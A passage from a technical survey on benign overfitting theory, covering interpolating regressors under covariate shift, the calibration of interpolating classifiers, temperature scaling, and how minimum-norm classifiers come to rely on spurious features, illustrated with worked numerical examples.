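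(source bias bound) × [ M + (n/r_k) × (largest target tail variance)/(largest source tail variance) ]

Here M is the largest ratio of target to source variance along any direction in the signal space, and r_k is the effective rank defined earlier, with the ridge parameter added to the tail variance sum.

Overfitting stays benign if these factors remain bounded as n grows. The noise term depends on the target's tail variances only through a weighted average. In the spike example, the squared tail weights sum to about 10 over 100,000 directions, so each is about 0.0001. Moving all of the tail variance of 100 into one direction gives a noise contribution of 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, as before. Tang and colleagues conclude that the source's tail must have high effective rank but the target's need not.

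The bias limits how far this can go. The model compensates for its shrunken signal weights by putting some extra weight on the tail, with a squared length of about 0.08. If the single direction of variance 100 lined up with these tail weights, it would add about 8 to the risk. The bound allows for this worst case and tolerates a largest target tail variance of up to about r_k/n times the source's, which is 100 times in the spike example. More tail directions raise this limit, so overparameterization makes the bias more robust to shifts in the tail.

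For the excess risk on the target to fall as fast as 1/n, Tang and colleagues' conditions are that

- the number of signal directions stays fixed and R_k is at least of order n²
- the shift factors in the variance and bias bounds stay bounded
- the true weights lie mostly in the signal directions
- the ridge parameter plus the tail variance sum is at most of order √n

They tested this rate with ten signal directions of variance 1 and n² tail directions of variance n^(−1.5). Larger signal or tail factors raised the minimum-norm interpolator's excess risk, but it still fell at close to 1/n even when they set one of the factors to 100. This agrees with the spike calculation, in which multiplying the tail variance by a fixed factor eventually does no harm.

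A strong shift within the signal directions also increases the number of examples needed before the theorem applies. That number grows in proportion to k when source and target agree on those directions, but as fast as k³ in the worst case, for example when nearly all target inputs lie along one of them.

### Large tail shifts and principal component regression

Tang and colleagues also study a case where no ridge parameter gives the 1/n rate. Ignoring constants, the source has k signal directions of variance 1 and √n tail directions of variance 1/√n. The target has variance 1 in all these directions, and the true weights are zero in the tail.

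A ridge parameter ρ has two opposing effects. Summed over the tail, the noise contributes about

σ²n/(√n + ρ)²

to the target risk, and shrinkage of the signal contributes about (ρ/(n + ρ))² if the true weights have length 1. Setting ρ = √n gives an excess risk of order 1/n on a target with no tail variance, but here the noise term is σ²/4 at every sample size. Noise and shrinkage balance when ρ is about n^(3/4), which makes both of order 1/√n. At n = 10,000, with σ² = 1 and ρ = 1,000, each is about 0.008. Tang and colleagues prove that no choice of ρ gives a faster rate.

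The model in this lower bound has only about √n directions, so it can't fit n noisy labels. The bound therefore shows that tail noise can also hurt a model that doesn't interpolate. The growing version of the spike example does allow interpolation, and ridge regression does worse there. If the target has variance 1 in every direction, the same balancing argument gives a best rate of only n^(−1/6).

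Principal component regression avoids most of this error by discarding the tail. In Tang and colleagues' version, half of the data serve to estimate the k directions with the largest variance, and the other half to fit an ordinary regression on those directions alone. The weights outside the estimated directions are exactly zero, so target variance there has nothing to multiply. If the true weights lie entirely in the signal directions, the excess risk is at most a constant times

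σ² Σ (τᵢ/λᵢ)/n + ‖w‖² (λ₁/λ_k)² × (largest target variance) × Δ²

with the sum over i ≤ k. The distance Δ measures how far the estimated signal space is tilted away from the true one. If the signal variances are of similar size and well above the tail's, Δ² is at most of order r/n, where r is the total source variance divided by the largest variance. In the √n example r is bounded, so principal component regression keeps the 1/n rate. In simulations, its excess risk fell as n^(−0.99), while the best ridge predictor's fell as n^(−0.48).

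The tilt still matters in the spike example. With 1,000 examples for finding the signal directions and another 1,000 for the regression, about 9 per cent of the squared length of each estimated direction lies in the tail. The fitted tail weights then have a squared length of about 0.1, compared with 10 for the interpolator. The estimated excess risks are:

| Method | Source | Tail variances × 100 | Variance 1 everywhere |
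|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.03 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Best ridge predictor for each target | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Principal component regression | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Ridge regression reduces the tail weights only by shrinking the signal weights as well, whereas principal component regression can remove the tail weights and keep the signal weights. Principal component regression also doesn't need a source tail of high effective rank. However, it loses any true signal in the tail, which could greatly increase the error under a large tail shift. Ridge regression and the interpolator lose nearly all of that signal too, because n examples cover only a small part of a much larger tail. Principal component regression also requires choosing how many directions to keep, the difficulty that Hao and Zhang raised.

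### The case for more parameters

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* (2021), compare larger and smaller interpolating models on the same data. Like Hassani and Javanmard, they use the random features model and let the number of examples, input dimension and number of hidden units grow in proportion. The inputs are Gaussian, and the true weights are random with the same variance in every direction.

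Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift hard if it moves variance from the source's high-variance directions to its low-variance ones. More precisely, the ratio of target to source variance in each direction, τᵢ/λᵢ, must never increase as λᵢ increases, and the total target variance must be at least the source's. Many shifts are neither harder nor easier than no shift under this definition, because their ratios both rise and fall as λᵢ increases. In their main results, the source and target have the same total variance, which they justify by the common practice of standardizing inputs.

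They prove that once a model without a ridge penalty has more hidden units than examples, adding units never increases its target error. Under a hard shift, adding units also never increases the gap between target and source error. Their longer paper, *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021), extends the analysis to shifts that change the total variance.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that a third of the source directions have variance 2 and the rest have variance 0.5, while the target has variance 1 in all of them. Take ReLU hidden units, two examples per input dimension and a noise variance of 0.1, and scale the problem so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Without a ridge penalty, their formulas give:

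| Hidden units per example | Source error | Target error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

All of these models fit the noisy labels exactly. The larger ones do better because using more random units reduces the error that depends on which units were drawn. With unlimited units, the model behaves like ridge regression because the nonlinearity acts as a penalty. The remaining gap of 0.05 comes from the data and that penalty, so adding units can't remove it.

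The target error in the table is a linear function of the source error, with a slope of 1.14. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that this relationship is linear for every shift in their setting, with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. They suggest that this explains the linear trends that experimenters had seen between image classifiers' accuracy on original and shifted test sets.

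Hao, Lin, Zou and Zhang (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They study a benign overfitting estimator whose excess risk tends to zero on the source distribution but remains a positive constant on the shifted one. Using a larger model or averaging the predictions of several models in an ensemble reduces this constant. They contrast this benefit of size with larger models' greater vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

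Tang and colleagues describe the shift in this work as a translation, which adds a constant to the features and leaves their covariance unchanged. The spike example shows why extra tail directions can help against such a shift. Suppose that every target input moves by the same vector of length 100, which lies in the tail and is unrelated to the training noise. The tail weights have a squared length of 10, and a random direction captures on average 1/p of it, where p is the number of tail directions, so the expected added error is 100² × 10/p. This is 1.0 with 100,000 tail directions and 0.1 with a million, provided that the tail's total source variance stays at 100. An adversary would shift the inputs in the direction of the weights and add the full 100² × 10 in both cases. Extra directions neither help nor hurt against an adversary in this example, because the length of the weights depends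 only on the total tail variance.

### Why the conclusions differ

How much extra directions help depends on how the target's tail changes as the model grows. In the example with tail variances multiplied by 100, the noise term is 1.0. Going from 100,000 to a million tail directions reduces it to 0.1 if the total target variance in the tail stays the same. But if each new direction has the same target variance as the old ones, 0.1, the noise term stays at 1.0 however large the model becomes. The first case includes a fixed translation, which spreads over the new directions, and the second includes a target with variance 1 in every direction.

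The papers also differ in what they compare. Mallinar and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues, mainly compare one method's error on the source and on the target. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare interpolating models of different sizes on the same pair of distributions, so a larger model can be better than a smaller one and still lose accuracy under the shift. Their theorem doesn't show that interpolation is better than a method that doesn't fit the noise. Their data also lack a very large low-variance tail, and in the limit they study, the error generally stays above zero even on the source. This setting makes the improvement with model size easier to see, but it provides little evidence on whether overfitting stays benign under a shift.

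Nor does sensitivity to low-variance directions require interpolation. For ordinary least squares with p input dimensions, n examples and p < n − 1, Tripuraneni and colleagues give the exact excess risk on the target for Gaussian inputs:

σ² × p/(n − p − 1) × (average of τᵢ/λᵢ)

With 100 dimensions, 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, the expected excess risk of least squares is 0.11 without a shift. It rises to 5.6 if half of the source variances are 1, the other half are 0.01, and the target variance is 1 in every direction. The model estimates the weights in the low-variance directions poorly because the source data contain little information about them. Under benign overfitting, an interpolator also stores label noise in these directions.

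### The best ridge parameter under shift

A ridge parameter that works well on the source may work poorly on the target. In the spike example, the best value on the source is about 10, which is hardly different from zero. If the tail variances increase a hundredfold, the best value is about 310, and it reduces the excess risk from 1.0 to 0.15. If the signal variances increase tenfold instead, the best value is about −40. This negative value cancels part of the tail's penalty and lowers the excess risk from about 0.18 to 0.15. It increases the tail noise but shrinks the signal less, and shrinkage of the signal adds more to the risk after the shift than before it.

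In 2024, Patil, Du and Tibshirani analysed the best ridge penalty under covariate and model shift and found that it can be negative. The predictor with the lowest target risk may therefore have a larger or smaller penalty than the interpolator.

Tripuraneni and colleagues find that with unlimited hidden units and equal total variances, the best ridge parameter is the same for every target distribution. This parameter makes the total penalty, including the part from the nonlinearity, equal to the noise variance. In the example with two source variances, the best parameter is negative because the nonlinearity alone penalizes the weights too much. Using this parameter reduces the source error from 0.11 to 0.08 and the target error from 0.16 to 0.12.

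The best ridge penalty doesn't depend on the target distribution when the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction. If the weights and noise are Gaussian, ridge regression with the right penalty gives the average of all weight vectors that remain plausible after seeing the data. This average minimizes the expected squared error at every input separately, so changing how often each input occurs can't change the best penalty. In the spike example, the true weights lie only in the signal directions, so this argument fails and the best penalty depends on the target. It also depends on the target in the random features model when the number of hidden units is limited. When that model has fewer units than examples, hard shifts can require a much larger penalty than the source distribution does.

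### Interpolating again on target data

The results so far concern models trained only on source data. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) adds a small labelled sample from the target. Its method first computes the minimum-norm interpolator on the source data, then finds the weight vector closest to it among those that fit every target label exactly.

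The target examples determine the new model's weights only within the space they span, where the weights equal those of the minimum-norm interpolator trained on target data alone. In all other directions, that interpolator has zero weight, while the new model keeps the source weights. This reduces the bias if the source and target tasks are similar, but it always adds some of the source's label noise. The noise from the target labels remains, so transfer can't reduce the variance below that of the target-only interpolator.

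For Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in all p directions, Kim and colleagues calculate when transfer helps. Let n_S be the number of source examples, q the squared length of the model shift divided by that of the target's true weights, and s the squared length of the target's true weights divided by the source's noise variance. Transfer has a lower expected excess risk than target-only training if and only if q is less than 1 and

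s(1 − q) > p/(p − n_S − 1)

Suppose that there are 1,000 directions and 100 target examples, that both noise variances are 1, that the target's true weights have squared length 10, and that q is 0.4. Training only on the target examples gives an expected excess risk of 9.1. Transfer from the best number of source examples, about 590, reduces the risk to 7.2. With 900 source examples, the risk rises to 12.4, because a source interpolator's weights are very noisy when it has nearly as many examples as directions. All three risks are too high for overfitting to be benign here, but the example shows that transfer can either lower or raise the risk.

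Kim and colleagues also identify a covariate shift they call a free lunch. If the source inputs have α times the target's variance in every direction, with α greater than 1, the error from source label noise falls by a factor of α and the bias stays the same. Larger source inputs with the same label noise determine the weights more accurately. In the variance bound for source-only training, every ratio of target to source variance is then 1/α. A weaker version, for upper bounds only, holds when just the leading directions of the two distributions align.

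Kim and colleagues' general theorem covers both model shift and covariate shift when each task on its own satisfies the conditions for benign overfitting. It assumes that the target variance in any direction is at most a constant times the source variance, which excludes the shifts that most harm an interpolator trained only on source data. The bound on the added noise also contains the reciprocal of the smallest source variance. In the growing version of the spike example, this reciprocal equals n. The bound then grows as n^(1/6) when the source and target samples are the same size, so it guarantees nothing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reciprocal may make the bound loose.

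In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the noise from the source fell quickly as the dimension increased. With 25 target examples and 75 from each of three sources, transfer from any one source had a lower average excess risk than target-only training, even with q as high as 0.6. When they also changed the source variances and rotated all their directions at random, transfer from one of the three sources gave worse predictions than target-only training. They use cross-validation on the target data to detect such sources, then average the models from the rest with weights that depend on their validation error. This average had the lowest error of the methods they compared, but unlike the source-only methods, it requires labelled target examples.

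## Theory of calibration for interpolating classifiers

An interpolating classifier can make near-optimal decisions and still be far too confident. Once a linear classifier fits every training label, logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so long training pushes confidence towards 100 per cent. Squared loss doesn't have this effect, and an interpolator whose excess squared risk tends to zero is calibrated in the limit.

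### Logistic loss and flipped labels

A logistic classifier with weights v assigns an input x probability 1/(1 + exp(−x·v)) of belonging to class +1. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. The loss on a training example is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y(x·v) is the score in favour of the example's label y = ±1.

Training data are separable if some weight vector gives every example a positive margin m, where m is the label (±1) times the classifier's score. Doubling such a vector doubles every margin, which lowers the logistic loss. For example, raising m from 5 to 10 cuts an example's loss from 0.007 to 0.00005. No finite weight vector minimizes the loss, so under gradient descent the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. The confidence at any input off the decision boundary then tends to 1. If the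 training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as examples, the data are separable whatever the labels are.

In the earlier example with 10 per cent of training and test labels flipped, let e be the share of fresh inputs that the classifier assigns to the wrong true class. It agrees with a noisy test label with probability 0.9(1 − e) + 0.1e = 0.9 − 0.8e. At full confidence, its calibration error is therefore

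0.1 + 0.8e

Benign overfitting removes only the second term. If the test labels are clean, the same classifier's calibration error is only e, which vanishes. In that case, a classifier that reports 90 per cent confidence is miscalibrated, because it is right almost every time.

Theorists use both conventions. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) compares test error with the noise rate, while *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) counts errors against the true class. Clean labels are the natural standard if the noise comes from annotators' mistakes. But if patients with identical measurements can have different outcomes, there is no clean label to recover, and a fully confident prediction misstates their risk.

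#### Confidence during training

The earlier example with 100 training inputs in 1,000,000 dimensions, ten of them mislabelled, shows how confidence changes after a classifier has fitted every label. The maximum-margin classifier gives all training examples the same score. Most of that score comes from each example's own noise, which a fresh input doesn't share, so a fresh input's score is only about 0.16 times as large. As training lengthens the weights, the estimates are:

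| Score at each training example | Training loss | Confidence on fresh inputs | Calibration error, noisy test labels | Calibration error, clean test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 14 | 0.0000008 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 10⁻¹³ | 99% | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In every row, the classifier fits all 100 labels and makes the same decisions, but against noisy test labels it goes from underconfident to calibrated to overconfident. Zero training error therefore doesn't determine calibration.

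In practice, training would also take very long to reach the last row. With a fixed step size, each gradient update shrinks in proportion to exp(−m), so the score grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching a score of 30 takes about nine million times as many steps as reaching 14.

### Early stopping and ridge penalties

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyzes overparameterized models with Gaussian inputs and labels that follow a logistic model. It proves that as gradient descent runs to convergence, the logistic risk (average logistic loss on fresh data) tends to infinity, and the average squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant.

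Wu and colleagues call this squared distance the calibration error, which is stricter than the usual definition used here. A classifier that always reports the overall frequency of a class is calibrated in the usual sense, but its probabilities can be far from the true ones for individual inputs. The converged classifier is miscalibrated even in the usual sense, because at full confidence its calibration error equals its error rate, which can't fall below that of the best possible classifier.

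If training stops at the right time, however, the excess logistic risk tends to zero for every problem of this kind in which the true scores have finite variance. The predicted probabilities then converge to the true ones. The stopping rule in the proof depends on the true weights, so the theorem describes ideally tuned training, not a usable algorithm. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) had already proved a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and much more general data.

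Wu and colleagues also identify problems in which interpolation makes the classifier's decisions less accurate. In these problems, the true weights involve only a few directions, and the number of input directions is of order n log n. Every classifier that fits all the training labels then has an excess classification error of at least order 1/√(log n). Ignoring constants, this lower bound falls only from 0.38 at n = 1,000 to 0.27 at n = 1,000,000. The excess error of interpolating classifiers therefore approaches zero very slowly, if at all, while early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error.

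A ridge penalty on the logistic loss limits the weights much as early stopping does. Wu and colleagues show that, with matched settings, the ratio of the two methods' weight vector lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between the vectors is at most 45 degrees.

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, bound calibration directly. They use smooth calibration error, which compares predictions with labels through weights that change gradually with the predicted probability. For a penalty λ and n examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

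√(λ + optimization error) + 6 × (complexity of the model class) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

The optimization error is how far training stops short of the minimum. The proof argues that if a smooth adjustment to the predicted probabilities could lower the loss by more than it raised the penalty, the penalized minimum would already include it. This argument requires the model class to contain such adjustments. Fujisawa and Futami prove that it does for one standard kernel with a single input, and give slower rates for other cases.

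A smaller λ reduces the first term but permits larger weights, which increases the complexity term. For kernel models, ignoring constants, the bound is smallest when λ is about 1/√n, where it is of order n^(−1/4). The bound is useless for a class that can fit any labels, because the complexity term doesn't shrink as n grows. Whether interpolators are calibrated therefore remains open, since an upper bound can't show that they are miscalibrated.

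### Squared loss and the conditional mean

Code the classes as 0 and 1, and let η(x) be the true probability of class 1 at input x. This is the conditional mean of the label. Let f(x) be the fitted value, cut off at 0 and 1. The classifier's confidence is c = max(f, 1 − f). If a is the true probability that its predicted class is right, then |c − a| = |f − η| at every input. Hence

CE(f) = E |E[c − a | c]| ≤ E |c − a| = E |f − η|

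E |f − η| ≤ √(E (f − η)²)

The first inequality holds because errors can cancel among inputs with the same confidence. The second holds because a mean absolute value is at most the root mean square. For squared loss, E(f − η)² equals the excess risk, so the calibration error goes to zero if the excess risk does, and an excess risk of 0.0004 guarantees a calibration error of at most 0.02.

A predictor can do this and still interpolate exactly. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, such a predictor approaches 0.9 for inputs of class 1 and 0.1 for inputs of class 0, but returns exactly 0 or 1 at the training examples. The smooth average with narrow spikes described at the start behaves this way when η is smooth.

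The nearest-neighbour rule returns 0 or 1 everywhere, so it is always fully confident and doesn't converge to the conditional mean. When the nearest neighbour has the same true class as the test point, their noisy labels agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The rule's calibration error is therefore 0.18, which equals E|f − η|, so the first inequality can't be improved in general.

Training with squared loss doesn't guarantee calibration. In the example with 1,000,000 dimensions, the minimum-norm interpolator of labels ±1 has the same direction as the maximum-margin classifier, because both give every training example the same margin. Its output at a fresh input is about ±0.16, which corresponds to a probability of 58 per cent for the predicted class. Its decisions are nearly perfect, so the overfitting is benign for classification error. It is not benign for squared loss, because the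 classifier is underconfident by about 0.32 on noisy labels.

Whether benign overfitting harms calibration therefore depends on which risk tends to zero. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) illustrates this by counting the bits in an optimal output. In his example, an informative feature takes eight equally likely values, four for each class. Labels flip with probability 0.2 for half of the values in each class and 0.1 for the rest. To minimize classification error, a classifier only has to output the class, which is one bit. Under logarithmic loss (used in logistic regression), the best output is one of four probabilities, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 or 0.9, which is two bits. A classifier can therefore have optimal classification error even if its output carries no information about which inputs have noisier labels.

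A calibrated interpolator is also possible with logistic loss. A predictor could report the true probabilities everywhere except in tiny regions around the training examples, where it is nearly certain of the training label. Its training loss and excess logistic risk could both be almost zero. Gradient descent on a linear model can't produce these spikes in confidence just by scaling up the weights, because that raises confidence at every input.

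### Overconfidence without interpolation

Classifiers can also be overconfident when they don't interpolate. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) studies logistic regression without a penalty in the setting that should suit it best, where the inputs are Gaussian with d independent coordinates and the labels follow a logistic model with true weights w. As d and the number of examples n grow with d/n fixed at a small value, the classifier is overconfident at every reported probability p between 0.5 and 1. The gap between p and how often the predicted label is correct is approximately C × d/n, where C is positive and depends on p and the length of w.

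To see why, write g(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) for the logistic function, ŵ for the fitted weights and θ for the angle between ŵ and w. Consider all inputs with fitted score s, for which the classifier reports p = g(s). Their true scores aren't all equal, because the fitted direction is slightly wrong. They follow a Gaussian distribution, which gives the gap

p − E g((‖w‖/‖ŵ‖) cos θ × s + ‖w‖ sin θ × Z)

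where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. Estimation error makes ŵ longer than w, so the average true score is smaller than s. The remaining spread in the true scores lowers the average probability further, because g is concave for positive scores.

For true weights of length 1, the formula implies that events predicted at 90 per cent happen about 88.7 per cent of the time with 100 examples per weight, and about 84 per cent of the time with 20. Bai and colleagues found that simulations with d = 100 and d/n up to 0.25 closely matched their theory. The consistent overconfidence appears when the number of weights grows with the sample. In classical theory, where d stays fixed as n grows, the error at a given p is about equally likely to be positive or negative.

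The result also depends on how scores become probabilities. Bai and colleagues replace g with other increasing functions in both the data and the model. Any symmetric function that is concave for positive scores leads to overconfidence at every level. They also construct one that curves the other way near zero:

1/2 + (s − sin s)/(4π), for scores between −2π and 2π

This produces weak underconfidence, which appears in their simulations only for reported probabilities between about 0.50 and 0.51. They show that underconfidence can't occur at every reported probability in this setting, because a bounded increasing function must be concave somewhere.

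These results show that overconfidence doesn't require interpolation or even overparameterization, but they don't show that interpolation is harmless. Bai and colleagues start from the separable case, where a classifier with very large weights predicts probabilities close to 0 or 1. In their main setting, the overconfidence gap is proportional to d/n, so it disappears with enough data. But the gap of 0.1 in the flipped-label example remains at any sample size if training on separable data runs to convergence.

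More recent exact theory for this kind of model also assumes that a finite fit exists. Under that assumption, *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) derives the limiting distribution of errors in estimating an unpenalized model's log loss and squared probability error.

### Model size and the interpolation threshold

In Bai and colleagues' model, d is both the input dimension and the number of weights, so their result can't separate the effect of a larger model from the effect of a harder problem. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, separate the two with the random features model. They keep two examples per input dimension and vary only the number p of random hidden units. The labels are so noisy that even a classifier that uses the true probabilities has an error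 of 33 per cent.

Clarté and colleagues compare several ways to set the ridge penalty, with these results for predictions made at 75 per cent confidence:

| Classifier | Calibration as the model grows |
|---|---|
| Almost no penalty | Overconfident throughout, worst at the interpolation threshold |
| Penalty tuned for classification error | Overconfident throughout, still with a peak near the threshold |
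| Penalty tuned for test loss | Better calibrated, moving from overconfident to underconfident |
| Empirical Bayes | Close to calibrated throughout, without a peak |

The interpolation threshold is the model size at which the training data become separable. At this threshold, without a penalty, the true probability averages only 50 per cent among inputs to which the classifier assigns a probability of 75 per cent. This gap of 0.25 is the worst possible at that confidence level. Beyond the threshold, calibration improves as the model grows, so overparameterization can help when the number of examples and the input dimension are fixed.

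That improvement requires weights of finite length, which a small positive penalty produces. With a penalty of exactly zero, the weights on separable data would be infinitely long at every model size beyond the threshold. Only inputs on the decision boundary could then get a confidence of 75 per cent, and the gap would stay at 0.25. The peak probably occurs because the margin between the classes is smallest just past the threshold, so the classifier must have its longest weights there to lower the training loss. Extra units widen the margin.

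Choosing the penalty to maximize accuracy removes the peak in classification error at the threshold but not the peak in calibration error. Accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector, so this penalty can leave the vector too long. Test loss does depend on the length, so choosing the penalty to minimize test loss gives a better-calibrated classifier. That classifier makes slightly more errors, so Clarté and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

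Empirical Bayes averages the predictions of many weight vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the training labels well and were plausible beforehand. It chooses the penalty under which the training labels are most probable, so it needs no validation set. Its error is almost the same as that of the classifier tuned for test loss. The averaging takes a lot of computation for large models, so practitioners often use the Laplace approximation, which averages over a Gaussian distribution centred on the single best weight vector. In this model, the approximation makes the same decisions as that vector but always with lower confidence. This helps an overconfident classifier but harms one that is already calibrated, and Clarté and colleagues consider the approximation unreliable.

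### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the length of the weights after training. It divides all of the model's class scores by one number, the temperature T, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. Practitioners usually choose the T that minimizes the logarithmic loss on held-out labelled examples. In the flipped-label example, the classifier's 99 per cent confidence on fresh inputs corresponds to a score of about 4.8. A temperature of 2.2 reduces the score to about 2.2 and the confidence to 90 per cent.

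In the random features model, Clarté and colleagues find that temperature scaling reduces the calibration gap to about 0.001 and removes the peak at the interpolation threshold. Choosing the regularization penalty that minimizes classification error and then applying temperature scaling gives the lowest error of the practical methods and good calibration. Accuracy and calibration therefore don't trade off in this model if one extra parameter can set the scale of the logits.

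Temperature scaling an interpolating classifier requires held-out data. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the best temperature T is unique and positive if the classifier makes at least one error on the examples used for tuning. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and scaling raises confidence to 100 per cent. This always happens when an interpolator is tuned on its training set, because it makes no errors there. It can also happen with a small held-out set, since a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy makes no errors on 20 held-out examples about 12 per cent of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not allowing T to fall below 1, or adding a little regularization.

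Temperature scaling also calibrates the model to whatever labels the held-out set contains. If 10 per cent of those labels are flipped, the classifier's confidence after scaling is 90 per cent, which is too low for the true class.

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes, so it changes no decisions and leaves in place any classification errors that occur under attack, in a subgroup or after a distribution shift. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear transformation of the scores that always preserves the decisions. More flexible transformations can fit the probabilities better but may lower accuracy.

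A single temperature also cannot restore information that the scores lack. In Nikolaou's example, if a classifier gives all inputs of a class the same score, the fitted confidence is 85 per cent. This is calibrated on average, but it is 5 percentage points too high for half of the inputs and 5 points too low for the rest.

#### The best correction for a linear classifier

Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, work out how much confidence the score of a linear classifier can justify when n and d grow in proportion. The inputs are Gaussian, and the true scores have variance 1. Let u be an input's fitted score divided by the standard deviation of the fitted scores, and let θ be the angle between the fitted and true weights, measured relative to the input variances. Their angular predictor reports

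E g(cos θ × u + sin θ × Z)

This is the average true probability among inputs with that score, so it is calibrated. Among all predictors that use only the score, it is also the closest to the true probabilities by squared distance and many other measures. It does not depend on the length of the fitted weights. For example, with an angle of 60 degrees, an input with u = 1 should get a probability of about 61 per cent, but a classifier with extremely long weights would give it nearly 100 per cent.

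Li and Sur also analyse Platt scaling, which adds a constant to the rescaled score. They prove that it converges to the angular predictor as the held-out set grows, if the true probabilities follow a Gaussian distribution function of the score, which is close in shape to the logistic function. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 inputs, Platt scaling calibrated poorly with 100 held-out examples but worked with 20,000.

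The angular predictor needs an estimate of θ. Li and Sur show how to compute one, mostly from the training data, but the estimate was unstable on features taken from real data sets. They therefore simulated labels for those features and gave the predictor the true angle. On features from a pretrained image network, with 300 training examples and 512 features, the calibration error was 0.124 before correction and 0.020 with the angular predictor. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.056 with 100 held-out examples and 0.026 with 500. The angular result is optimistic because nobody knows the true angle in an application.

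## Theory of subgroup error and reweighting for interpolating classifiers

A guarantee of low average error does not rule out high error in a small subgroup, because a subgroup that makes up 1 per cent of the data and has an excess error of 1.0 adds only 0.01 to the average. The earlier guarantee for groups with a fixed share of the population assumes that the overall excess risk keeps falling and that labels depend on inputs in the same way in every group. Much of the theory of subgroup error drops the second assumption and studies features that predict the label in most of the population but are misleading in the rest.

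### Why the minimum-norm classifier uses a spurious feature

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, analyse a linear classifier for labels y = ±1. Its inputs have three parts:

- a core feature, equal to y plus Gaussian noise of variance σ_core²
- a spurious feature, equal to a plus Gaussian noise of variance σ_spu², where a = y in the majority and a = −y in the minority
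- N noise features with total variance σ_noise², which carry no information about y

For example, in a set of bird photographs where most waterbirds appear in front of water, the core feature could be the bird and the spurious feature the background. All the labels are correct, so the classifier has no label noise to fit, but it still has to fit examples where the feature it mainly relies on predicts the wrong label.

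With enough noise features, some classifier fits every training label. Long training with logistic loss leads to the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier has the same direction as the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its label. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, 100 of them from the minority, with σ_core² = 1, σ_spu² = 0, σ_noise² = 1 and a very large N. The length of the weights depends on how many examples the noise features have to fit.

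1. As in the spike example, the classifier can correct a single score by adding a multiple of that example's noise part to the weights. The noise parts here have length 1, so raising a score by t adds t² to the squared length. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorizing the example.
2. A classifier that uses the spurious feature with a weight of about 1 gives the 9,900 majority examples scores of about 1. The minority examples get about −1, so it must raise each by 2, which adds 4 to the squared length. The total is about 400.
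3. A classifier that uses only the core feature treats both groups alike, but the feature is noisy. Even with the best weight, about two thirds of all examples score below 1 and need some memorizing. The total is about 4,600.
4. The shortest vector overall has a squared length of about 360. It gives the spurious feature a weight of about 1 and the core feature a weight of about 0.2.

This classifier misclassifies almost every new minority input because its core weight is too small to override the spurious feature. Its average error is about 1 per cent because it classifies almost every majority input correctly. A classifier that used only the core feature would err on 16 per cent of inputs in every group. In this example, a purely spurious classifier has a shorter weight vector than a purely core one whenever the minority's share is below about 13 per cent.

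The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues has stricter conditions. For a large enough N, the worst-group error of the maximum-margin classifier is at least 2/3 with high probability if

- the majority makes up at least 2,000/2,001 of the training set, and the minority has at least 100 examples
- σ_core² is at least 1
- σ_spu² is at most 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples
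- σ_noise² is at most n_maj/360,000

The conditions on group size already imply more than 200,000 training examples. The limit on σ_noise² keeps the weight norm needed to memorize an example from becoming too small. If the noise parts were extremely long, the classifier would approach the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. It would weight the core and spurious features almost equally, and its minority error would be close to one half.

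Without noise features, a classifier trained with extra weight on the minority has a worst-group error below 1/4 under comparable conditions. But the harm from extra features depends on the data. In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority was large enough and the spurious feature informative enough, and they did better when the groups were equal in size. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) also finds that minority accuracy falls as overparameterization increases in linear models with a strong signal.

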